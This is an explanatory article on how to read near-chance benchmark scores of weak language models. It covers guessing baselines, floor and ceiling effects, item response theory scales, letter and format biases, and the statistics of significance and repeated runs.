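# Chance-level scores, guessing and floor effects when weak AI models take hard benchmarks

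## What does it mean for an AI model to score at chance?

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question has a short list of possible answers, one of them correct, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. A test-taker who knows nothing can still get some questions right by guessing. The *chance level* is the expected score of uniform random guessing, which is 1/k on questions with k options, or 25% with four options and 50% with two. A model scores at chance when its accuracy is close enough to this level that random guessing could have produced it. Small and early language models often score at chance on tests that researchers wrote for the strongest systems, and such scores give almost no information about how weak those models are or which is better.

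### The chance level on real benchmarks

The best-known case is MMLU, a collection of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave the model each question followed by the word "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigned the highest probability of coming next as its answer. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The three smaller versions, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%.

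Among the three smaller models, a nearly fivefold increase in size had no visible effect on the score, and the middle one came last. On older and easier tests of commonsense and language understanding, Hendrycks and colleagues show the smaller models starting well above chance and improving more steadily with size, so their similar MMLU scores don't mean the three were equally capable. Factors other than size also affect the score. UnifiedQA, which is slightly smaller than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 but had extra training on question answering, reached 48.9% on MMLU.

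The same thing still happens with models trained today on small budgets. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), a study of a method for generating the weights of small language models, all 435 models tested on MMLU scored within five questions of 24.2%. Differences that small are useless for ranking models, and the study leaves MMLU out of its results.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, also has four options and a chance level of 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test was released, 14 points above chance. People can score near chance too. On the larger GPQA collection that includes the Diamond set, skilled validators from outside the field scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

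More options per question lower the chance level. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has up to ten options per question, and people usually quote its chance level as 10%. Random guessing would actually score about 11% on average, because some questions have fewer than ten options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *MMLU-Pro* that 83% of its 12,032 questions have ten options and that the average is 9.47. The weakest model in their main results, Gemma-2B, scored 15.9%.

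Free-response tests give no list of answers to choose from, so the chance level is close to 0%. The usual example is FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics is below 1% (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model taking the current version submits a short computer program that returns its answer and earns either one point or none.

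The chance level is the average score expected from random guessing, and a model can score far below it. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond 16 times on each of several older models and found average scores of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. The scores were this low because a model gets no credit for a question if it doesn't state its answer in the required form. Wang and colleagues used a different rule for MMLU-Pro, in which the scoring program picks a random option when it can't find an answer in the model's output. The same failure therefore moves a score towards 0% in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond runs and towards the chance level on MMLU-Pro, so interpreting a very low score requires knowing which rule was used.

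### Floors and ceilings

A *floor effect* occurs when a test is so hard that weak test-takers of different ability get the same lowest score. That score is normally the chance level on a multiple-choice test and about zero on a free-response test. A *ceiling effect* occurs when a test is so easy, or its answer key so faulty, that strong test-takers of different ability get the same top score. The scores of three invented models on two invented four-option tests show how the effects combine.

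| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% |
| B | 97% | 25% |
| C | 97% | 70% |

A and B would look equal on the hard test alone, as would B and C on the easy test alone. The two tests together give the right order, A below B below C, but not the distances between the models. B's lead over A may be larger than the 37-point gap on the easy test suggests, because B got nearly every question right and had little room to score higher. B's 25% on the hard test doesn't show whether B is just short of that test's level or far below it. Chance correction, which rescales scores so that the chance level becomes 0, would change both 25% scores to 0 and leave A and B tied.

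When Besiroglu and colleagues introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, they tested six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None solved more than 2% of the problems, so all six were nearly tied at the floor of the scale.

Near the top of the scale, Wang and colleagues observed that scores for most of the strongest models of early and mid-2024 had levelled off between 86% and 87% on MMLU. They suspected that wrong or unanswerable questions were part of the reason, and when they reviewed the MMLU questions they reused, they found 350 with an incorrect answer in the key. Scores spread out again on their harder test, MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by nine points, compared with one point on MMLU.

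Benchmarks other than MMLU also have faulty answer keys. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. With that many errors, a model that solved every problem correctly would have lost marks for some of its correct answers.

### Ability, difficulty and the two-parameter curve

The table of invented models suggests that a score depends on two things, how good the model is and how hard the questions are. *Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes this exact. An IRT model gives the probability that a certain test-taker answers a certain question correctly. Each test-taker gets one number, the *ability* θ. Each question gets a *difficulty* b, which lies on the same line as ability, so that one can say of a person or a machine that it stands above or below a question. In the *two-parameter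 model* a question also has a *discrimination* a, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near the question's difficulty. The formula is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A test-taker whose ability θ equals the difficulty b has θ − b = 0 and succeeds half the time.

On a question with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2, a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance of answering correctly. The chance falls to 50% at ability 1, 12% at ability 0, 1.8% at ability −1 and 0.25% at ability −2. Moving from ability 0 to 1 raises the expected score by 38 percentage points, but moving from −2 to −1 raises it by only about 1.5 points, or three questions on a test of 198 such questions. The floor effect is the flat left end of the curve, where weaker models still differ in ability but have nearly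 the same expected score.

It helps to express the probability of success as a logit. The *logit* of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 88% has a logit of 2, and 12% has a logit of −2. In the two-parameter model, the logit of success is a(θ − b), which is a straight line in ability. In the example, each one-unit step in ability therefore moves the logit by 2, at the bottom of the curve as much as in the middle. This is why most scales of this kind use logits or some multiple of them. However, the logit approaches minus infinity as p approaches 0, so near the floor a few lucky or unlucky answers can change an estimate a lot.

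A test's discrimination determines how wide a range of ability it can measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same curve to whole benchmarks and compares two of equal difficulty on its scale. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark better separates models close to its level, but scores approach its floor and ceiling sooner as capability moves away from that level.

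Researchers now fit such models to the answers of many AI systems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models. The two-parameter curve has a defect on multiple-choice tests because it falls to zero as ability falls, while a test-taker guessing among four options is still right a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter to allow for this.

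### One line for several generations of models

A *capability scale* places models and benchmarks on one numerical line, so two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by treating each benchmark as a single large question with its own difficulty and slope, and fitting the two-parameter curve to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

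The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so they have to be set by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes does not change any prediction. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy test of commonsense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a later scale of the same type, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that index. This score is meaningful only relative to others, and it places Astra 16 points above GPT-5, somewhat less than the 20 points between the two anchor models.

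Benchmarks need a common reference line because they are short-lived. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models reach the ceiling and the test no longer separates them. MMLU, released in 2020, had saturated by 2024. *GPQA Diamond*, an archived results page from Vals AI, which tests models, shows the top three systems between 94.7% and 95.5% as of September 2026. The company no longer runs the test on new releases.

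FrontierMath scores also rose, probably faster than the benchmark's makers expected. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and that its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on that tier.

When a test becomes too easy for the best models, researchers write a harder one, and older models score at its floor. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath. On an easier test, WinoGrande, two strong models of late 2024 and 2025, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right. Anyone who wants to compare models from GPT-2 or GPT-3 to those of 2026 on a single scale has to combine tests that were each informative for only a few years,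 and decide how to treat weak models' scores on tests that weren't designed for them.

Discarding such scores would shrink a dataset that is already sparse. The 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues collected cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The researchers used their scale to estimate how fast AI is improving and to project the trend forward. If the early models are placed too high on that scale, later progress looks slower than it was, and if they are placed too low, it looks faster.

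Schools have had the same difficulty for more than a century. *Vertical scaling* puts tests of different difficulty, such as those for successive school grades, on one scale so that a pupil's growth from year to year can be measured. Tong and Kolen (2010) explain in *Scaling* that raw scores aren't enough for this, because two pupils who each answer 20 of 30 questions correctly may not have reached the same level if their questions were different. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, gives the typical example of a third grader and a fourth grader who each take their own grade's mathematics test. The idea goes back to the intelligence test that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published in France in 1905, a series of increasingly difficult tasks for children aged 3 to 13. According to Moses (2025) in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone put all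 of the test's questions on one continuous scale in 1925 and found them "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges".

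## Are models that score at chance really guessing?

Few language models pick their answers at random. When the most probable letter counts as the answer, as in the GPT-3 tests on MMLU, the same model will normally give the same answers if tested again. Several different answer patterns can still produce a score of about 25%. The pattern matters because some make the score understate the model's knowledge.

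### Always the same letter

The small models in *A Night at the LLM Zoo* scored close to chance on MMLU, but their scores were too similar for guessing. The study trained 300 models of the GPT-2 design on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French, and generated the weights of others. All 435 scores fell in a band around 24.2%, or about 479 to 489 right answers out of 2,000 questions. A random guesser would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 19, and would land in that band only about one time in six. The scores of 435 independent guessers would have spread over roughly a hundred questions.

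The probabilities the models gave the four letters differed on every question, but the most probable letter almost never changed. A model that always gives the same letter is right whenever that letter is the correct answer, so the 24.2% reflects how often that was the case. The models were still far from identical. When two models had each trained on a single kind of text, they predicted a different next token (a word or piece of a word) at 37% to 41% of positions in a held-out text if the kinds were different, and at 17% to 19% if they were the same.

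If a model always picks the same letter, its score depends on which letter it picks. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report that A is correct for 23.1% of MMLU questions on average across subjects, B for 24.5%, C for 25.4% and D for 27.0%. GPT-2 scored 23.1%, the same as the share of A. When they rearranged the options so that A was never correct, GPT-2 fell to 0.7%, although random guessing would still score 25%. On the versions in which B, C or D was never correct, GPT-2 scored 32% to 34%, because A was then correct a third of the time.

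Models that score well above the floor can have a weaker form of the same habit. Mistral's score fell from 39.3% to 27.3% when A was never the correct answer, while Llama 3's fell only from 57.4% to 56.0%. Moore and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, which MMLU prompts often include, so the habit may be weaker in ordinary runs.

A model that repeatedly answers A could have a bias toward the letter, the first position, or the text of that option. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found that 11 of 13 models kept answering A when the options were shuffled, regardless of the text beside it. Moore and colleagues separated letter from position with a prompt that contained no question and four options that all read "choice". They ran it with the letters in all 24 possible orders, and every model they tested still favoured A on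 average.

An uneven answer key can skew how often a model picks each letter even if the model has no position bias, so letter counts alone are not a reliable test for that bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) avoids this problem by rotating each question's options through all the positions. A model that follows the content picks the same option every time, so its answers to that question fall once on each position. Any remaining imbalance must come from questions where the model's choice changed with the order.

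### Unfamiliar formats

A model can also fail because it hasn't yet learned to answer with a letter, which is a separate skill. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave 15 base models the same questions in two formats. Base models are trained to continue text and have not yet been adapted to follow instructions. In the letter format, the prompt contains the question and its labelled options, and the program reads off the most probable letter. In the completion format, the prompt leaves out the list of options. The program places each option in turn after the word "Answer:" and computes the probability the model assigns to that text.

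Scoring each answer a to a question q by its raw probability P(a|q) would favour short answers, because every extra word lowers the probability. The program therefore often divides ln P(a|q) by the number of characters in the answer. For some tests, Gu and colleagues instead use ln(P(a|q)/P(a|u)), where u is just the word "Answer:". This measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase.

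The format made a large difference for weak models. ARC-Easy, in the table, is a set of grade-school science questions, nearly all with four options.

| Model | ARC-Easy, by letter | ARC-Easy, by text | MMLU, by letter | MMLU, by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0% | 63.4% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 70.6% | 84.0% | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7% | 89.6% | 79.8% | 60.7% |

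Falcon-7B gets four in five grade-school science questions right when scored by text, though its letter scores alone would make it look incapable of grade-school science. The strongest model does better when scored by letter, so text scoring understates its ability. Text scoring can't properly handle options such as "none of the above", and a model may assign a lower probability to a true answer in odd wording than to a false one in natural wording.

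A single model can switch from one format to the other during training. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424's letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its text scores already gave a usable signal. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar order for individual facts. Completing a sentence with the fact worked after about 70,000 training steps, picking it from a list after 99,000, and answering a negated form of the multiple-choice question only after 868,000.

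Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model in both formats and keeping the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows that rule. This seems sensible for comparing weak and strong models, but it slightly inflates scores near the floor, because the higher of two chance-level scores is on average above chance.

Text scoring also needs some caution, because an option can look right without the question. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites experiments by Balepur and others in which language models generally beat random guessing when they saw only the options. Nobody has fully explained how, but the models may have memorised some questions or inferred the question from the options. So a text score of 31%, like Pythia-1B's on MMLU, is weaker evidence of knowledge than a score of 80% on ARC-Easy.

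### What practice does to older models

If the format is the obstacle, practice with it should help, even when the practice questions come from other tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, when developers had begun to mention adding question-and-answer material to the training text. They then fitted the formula

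accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − t) + θN,

where r is the chance level, C the computation used in training, t the point at which scores leave the floor, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems without answer options.

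Next they trained all 56 models further on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The newer models' remaining advantage was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some rose from chance by more than ten points. The Pythia models had all been at chance on MMLU, so it was unclear whether making them larger helped. After the extra training, they followed much the same upward trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families.

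Two further comparisons, made without any extra training, suggest that the practice questions taught the older models a format rather than facts. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU by the text of the options, the newer models had no significant lead. The newer models also had no significant lead under the usual text scoring on ARC-Challenge, a harder companion to ARC-Easy, or on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. When the researchers rewrote these same questions with lettered options, keeping the facts needed the same, a lead appeared that was about as large as the one under MMLU's standard scoring.

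Training on 64,000 practice examples lowered the point at which the older models' MMLU scores began to rise, from about 10²² arithmetic operations of training (roughly the scale of Pythia-6.9B) to about 6 × 10²⁰ (the scale of Pythia-410M). When a model between these two points gets a chance-level letter score, the format is probably a large part of the reason. Models below the lower point stayed near chance even after practice, so a lack of knowledge is the more likely explanation for their scores.

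### Averages that happen to equal chance

A score of 25% on a four-option test can also be an average of results well above and well below chance. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of one group of 60 questions and 10% of the other 140. It gets 36 plus 14, or 50, of the 200 questions right, which is exactly the chance level, even though it wasn't guessing on either group.

*Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) trained small models first on French, German, Russian or Japanese and then on English, and tested their English with BLiMP. Each BLiMP question is a pair of sentences, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", and the model is right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Chance is 50%, and the model trained first on Russian averaged 52.8%. A reviewer objected that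 little could be learned from scores so close to chance.

The researchers replied that the average combines groups of questions with accuracies near 0% and groups with accuracies near 100%. The Russian-first model scored 95.3% on a group about irregular participles and 0.1% on a group about words like "ever", which need a suitable word such as "only" earlier in the sentence. It scored 11.4% on a group about pronouns, while the Japanese-first model scored 99.9% on the same group. These figures are averages over several training runs, so luck can't explain them.

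The reply shows that the models weren't guessing, but not that they had learned grammar where they scored high. If every pair in a group contrasts the same two words, a model that favors whichever word it treats as more common will score near 0% or near 100% without using the rest of the sentence. Oba and colleagues also argue that 50% can be an achievement, because models sometimes start out preferring the wrong rule and have to improve from near 0%. That can be true, but only scores from earlier in training can establish it.

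The pattern one finds depends on how one groups the questions. When Moore and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by the correct letter, GPT-2 was almost always right where the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. If the same questions were grouped by subject, accuracy would vary only mildly around 23%, because the share of A's differs between subjects by only a few points.

### Scores below chance

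A random guesser can score below chance on a short test, but won't keep doing so over many questions. Significance tests can establish how many are needed. If a model scores reliably below chance, and the scoring program can read its answers, then something is making the model favour wrong answers.

When a model scores below chance, the cause is often a tempting wrong option. If 70% of answers go to a common mistake and 10% go to each of the other three options, accuracy on that question is 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that has learned enough to find the mistake plausible can therefore score lower than one that has learned nothing.

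Agreement between models helps to find such questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve current models on medical exams, took the questions that all twelve missed, and flagged those where at least eight chose the same wrong answer. This agreement is suggestive but not conclusive, because twelve models picking at random among three wrong options would produce it on about 6% of questions, and a faulty answer key also produces it. The researchers therefore inspected the flagged questions.

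Some tests are deliberately hard for models because they keep only questions that earlier models failed. *SWAG* (2018), a test of choosing what happens next in a described video, used computer-written wrong endings. It replaced these repeatedly until simple classifiers that looked only at style fell from 60% accuracy to nearly chance. *HellaSwag* (2019) repeated the procedure with BERT, a much stronger language model. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% with the older kind of endings, but it fell below 30% with endings written by the first GPT, close to the chance level of 25%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-written questions, similarly rejected proposed questions that leading models of the time could answer. Most of its questions have no answer options, so guessing on them would score close to zero.

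Filtering brought BERT close to chance but not below it. It can push a model below chance only if the model repeats its errors. Suppose the makers of a test try 1,000 four-option questions on one model and keep the 750 it gets wrong. On a second attempt, the model will get about 25% of the 750 right if it guesses at random, and none if it always gives the same answers. A related model that makes some of the same errors will score somewhere in between, while an unrelated and perhaps much weaker model may still score 25%. The weaker model can therefore outscore the related one, so anyone placing both on a capability scale should know which models the test-makers used as a filter.

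A model can also score below chance by giving the same answer every time, especially on tests with two possible answers. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, tested Cloe, a compressed version of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B in which most weights can take only three values. Cloe scored 36.5% on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to. The more common answer was correct for 63.5% of the questions, so a model that always gave the rarer answer would also score exactly 36.5%. Reversing all of Cloe's answers would raise its score to 63.5%, which is above chance, without improving its understanding of pronouns.

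Always giving the same answer can also raise a score. Cloe scored 69.7% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, by always giving the more common answer. Malik and colleagues guard against this with *balanced accuracy*, which measures accuracy separately for the questions with each correct answer and averages the results, so any constant response gets 50% on a two-answer test. In tests by Gu and colleagues, OLMo-1B scored only 37.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, when it answered by letter. The same habit may also explain this score, because always giving the rarer answer would score 37.3% on the BoolQ sample that Malik and colleagues used.

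### At chance, so it knows nothing?

Falcon-7B contradicts this reading, because it was at chance when scored by letter on science questions that it mostly got right when scored by text. Cloe comes much closer to fitting it, though its score alone was not enough to show this. Cloe scored 23.0% on MMLU by letter and answered A to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, a habit that could have hidden real knowledge. After further fine-tuning, it answered A only about half the time, but its score rose to just 24.3%. When scored by the text of the options, it reached 27.3%, less than the 31.7% that Malik and colleagues give for always choosing the most common answer.

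They also trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict the correct letter from the numbers in Cloe's last layer. The probe was right 26.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the uncompressed original. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, four different checks gave nearly the same result, so compression probably destroyed most of the MMLU knowledge that the original had.

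Even so, Cloe does show some knowledge on other tests. It scored 54.7% on SciQ, a set of easier science questions where always giving the most common answer would earn 27.0%. After training on examples, it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with 89.8% accuracy. Results from the uncompressed original also show the risk of relying on any single check. It scored 44.7% on MMLU by letter, despite answering D 59% of the time, but only 27.0% by text. Text scoring alone would have put this model at the floor, even though the same method lifted Falcon-7B above it.

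## How far above chance must a score be to show any knowledge?

A model that guesses on every question of a four-option test will rarely score exactly 25%. Luck moves the score up or down, so a result slightly above chance is not yet evidence of knowledge. The margin above chance needed to show knowledge depends mainly on the number of questions.

### The standard error at chance

Suppose a model guesses at random among k options on each of n questions. Each guess is right with probability p = 1/k, and scoring it as 1 or 0 gives a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent guesses divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a guesser's score and the chance level:

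SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For GPQA Diamond, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75/198), or 3.1 percentage points. A significance test at the 5% level sets a threshold that a guesser reaches at most 5% of the time. Under a normal approximation, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above chance, or 30.1%. The exact binomial threshold is slightly higher. A guesser gets 60 or more questions right 5.3% of the time and 61 or more 3.8% of the time, so a model needs 61 correct answers, or 30.8%.

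| Test | Questions | Chance level | Standard error | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 25% | 3.1 points | 30.8% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25% | 0.37 points | 25.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | about 11% | 0.28 points | about 11.5% |

Hendrycks and colleagues give 14,079 test questions for MMLU, while *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) counts 14,042 in the released version. The difference changes the standard error by less than a thousandth of a point. For MMLU-Pro, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also gives 12,032 questions for the full test set.

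An error in the chance level matters more on tests this large. The option counts that Wang and colleagues give for MMLU-Pro imply a chance level of at least 10.8%. Using the customary 10% would set the threshold at about 10.5%, which a pure guesser would exceed more than four times in five. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) avoids this mistake by averaging over the actual option counts. Its test set has a few three-option questions, which raise chance from 25% to 25.04%.

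The formula also applies to models that don't guess at random, as long as the test puts the right answers in random positions. MMLU's right answers are not spread evenly across the options, so a model that always answers D scores 26.9%, which exceeds the 25.6% threshold with no knowledge of the material.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the small GPT-3 models' scores near random, but 25.9% and 26.0% are about 2.5 and 2.7 standard errors above chance, which is enough to pass the test. The smallest model's whole margin comes from the social science questions, where it scored 30.9%. The next larger model scored 21.6% on the same questions. With 3,077 questions, the standard error is only 0.8 points, so neither score looks like random guessing. Always answering D would score 31.1% on these questions and always answering A would score 21.7%, almost exactly what the two models scored. That doesn't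 prove the models kept repeating one letter, but letter preference explains the scores at least as well as knowledge does.

Passing the test therefore rules out random guessing, but a model can still get a high score without knowledge in other ways. *A System 1 Decision Model* describes another of these. Many answers recur in its training data, so a model can beat chance by preferring answers that were often correct there. The study checks for this with a baseline that is not given the question, which is a stricter comparison than 1/k.

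### How much knowledge a test can detect

If a model knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or 28.75%. That is only 3.75 points above chance, because the model would have guessed a quarter of the known answers correctly anyway.

The *power* of a test is the probability that such a model clears the bar. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of questions must be about

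n = ((1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))²,

where p₀ is the chance level and p₁ the model's expected score. The 1.645 keeps lucky guessers below the bar, and the 0.842 lifts the model far enough above it to pass four times in five. With p₀ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.2875, n comes to about 850.

GPQA Diamond has less than a quarter of that many questions. A model that can answer 5% of them without guessing would get the 61 right answers needed to pass the test only about 28% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model must be able to answer about 11% without guessing. The equivalent figure is about 1.2% on MMLU and about 0.8% on MMLU-Pro.

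Detecting the same 5% takes about 2,470 questions with two options but only about 310 with ten, because with more options guesses add less noise and each known answer raises the score more. Halving the share to 2.5% on a four-option test roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, from 850 to about 3,350.

Comparing two weak models is harder than comparing one with chance, because both scores are noisy. Telling a pure guesser from the model that can answer 5% of questions without guessing takes about 1,700 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, which removes noise when they tend to get the same questions right or wrong. In one of his examples, with partly correlated scores, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. This method helps little near the floor, because a pure guesser is equally likely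 to get any question right.

### The best of many guessers

These thresholds all assume one model and one attempt. If 100 pure guessers take GPQA Diamond, about four should reach 61 right answers, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. The best of the 100 is expected to score about 33%. To keep the chance that any of them passes by luck at 5%, the threshold would have to be 71 right answers, or 35.9%.

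The same thing happens when someone searches one model's results for its best subject. The smallest MMLU subjects have 100 questions. If all 57 subjects were that size, a guesser would score about 35% on its best one. An uneven answer key can raise a score even more. According to the counts in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), D is correct for 41 of the 100 college chemistry questions, so a model that always answered D would score 41%.

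Prompts are another thing to search over. Researchers often try many versions of a prompt, with different worked examples or instructions, and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should face the best of t random guessers. Let F(j) be the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n questions right. All t guessers stay at or below j with probability F(j)^t, so the best of them gets exactly j right with probability F(j)^t − F(j − 1)^t. The *maximum random baseline* is the average of the best score:

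E[best score] = (1/n) Σ j·(F(j)^t − F(j − 1)^t), summed over j from 0 to n.

With t = 1, the expected best score is the ordinary chance level. On a two-option test with 100 questions, ten attempts raise it from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 attempts to reach 57.5%. About half of searches over pure guessers would still beat this expected score, so Yauney and Mimno also give the probability that the best of t guessers gets at least j questions right, which is 1 − F(j − 1)^t.

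The researchers tested six language models of about 7 billion parameters, three base models and three trained to follow instructions, all compressed to four bits per weight. The test used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a selection from a large collaborative benchmark, with at most 200 questions per task. For prompts with one, two and four worked examples, the researchers generally tried 200 choices of examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 results, 255 beat the ordinary chance level, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the maximum random baseline.

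Four tasks, including identifying languages and guessing films from emoji, account for 44 of those 56 cases. On eight of the 16 tasks, the two baselines always led to the same conclusion. The rate also depends on how weak the models are and how many prompts one tries. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed three sets of published prompt experiments, only 3% to 10% of the results above chance failed to beat the stronger baseline.

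They also checked whether the stronger baseline predicts performance on new questions. They split each task at random, chose the best prompt on three quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest. In 82% of cases, comparing the first score with ordinary chance correctly predicted whether the new score would beat chance, against 79% for the stronger baseline. But the new score beat chance in 73% of cases, so a rule that nearly always predicts success does well here. The stronger baseline gave fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice for deciding whether a weak model knows anything.

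The formula assumes that the t attempts are independent, but two prompts given to the same model often produce similar answers. Similar attempts give the model fewer chances to get lucky, so the baseline is probably too strict in such cases, and some of the 56 results may reflect real knowledge. Readers also need to know t to apply the formula. Yauney and Mimno checked a random sample of 20 conference papers on prompting with worked examples. Three said they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of these gave the number of evaluations.

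Leaderboards also involve many comparisons. In one public comparison of models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Asking the same questions again

Evaluators can also run a small test several times. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, people usually run tests such as GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the scores. Miller shows what this can achieve by splitting the variance of a score into two parts:

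Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n.

Here x is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly, σ² is the variance of its repeated answers to that question, and K is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second part, because the first depends on which questions happen to be on the test.

A pure guesser has a 25% chance of getting each question right, so all the noise in its score comes from random variation in its answers. Averaging sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond reduces its standard error from 3.1 to 0.8 points. A model that always gives the same answers has none of this noise, so further runs don't reduce its standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if both models would give the same answers every time, the two-question lead means little,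 because another set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

Miller warns against treating repeated answers as answers to new questions. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 answers, and if these were independent, a score of 26.3% would be significantly above chance. But a model that has no knowledge and gives the same answers in every run would reach that score about three times in ten, because each lucky guess is counted sixteen times. Shuffling the options between runs solves this problem for a model that always picks the same letter, but not for one that chooses options by their wording.

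Real models fall between these extremes. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond 16 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported 55% with a standard error of 3 points. A single run would have had a standard error of about 3.5 points, so repetition reduced the uncertainty only slightly. Wang found that repetition helps more when comparing two models on the same questions, because variation between repeated answers was generally the larger part of the noise at the usual settings for output randomness.

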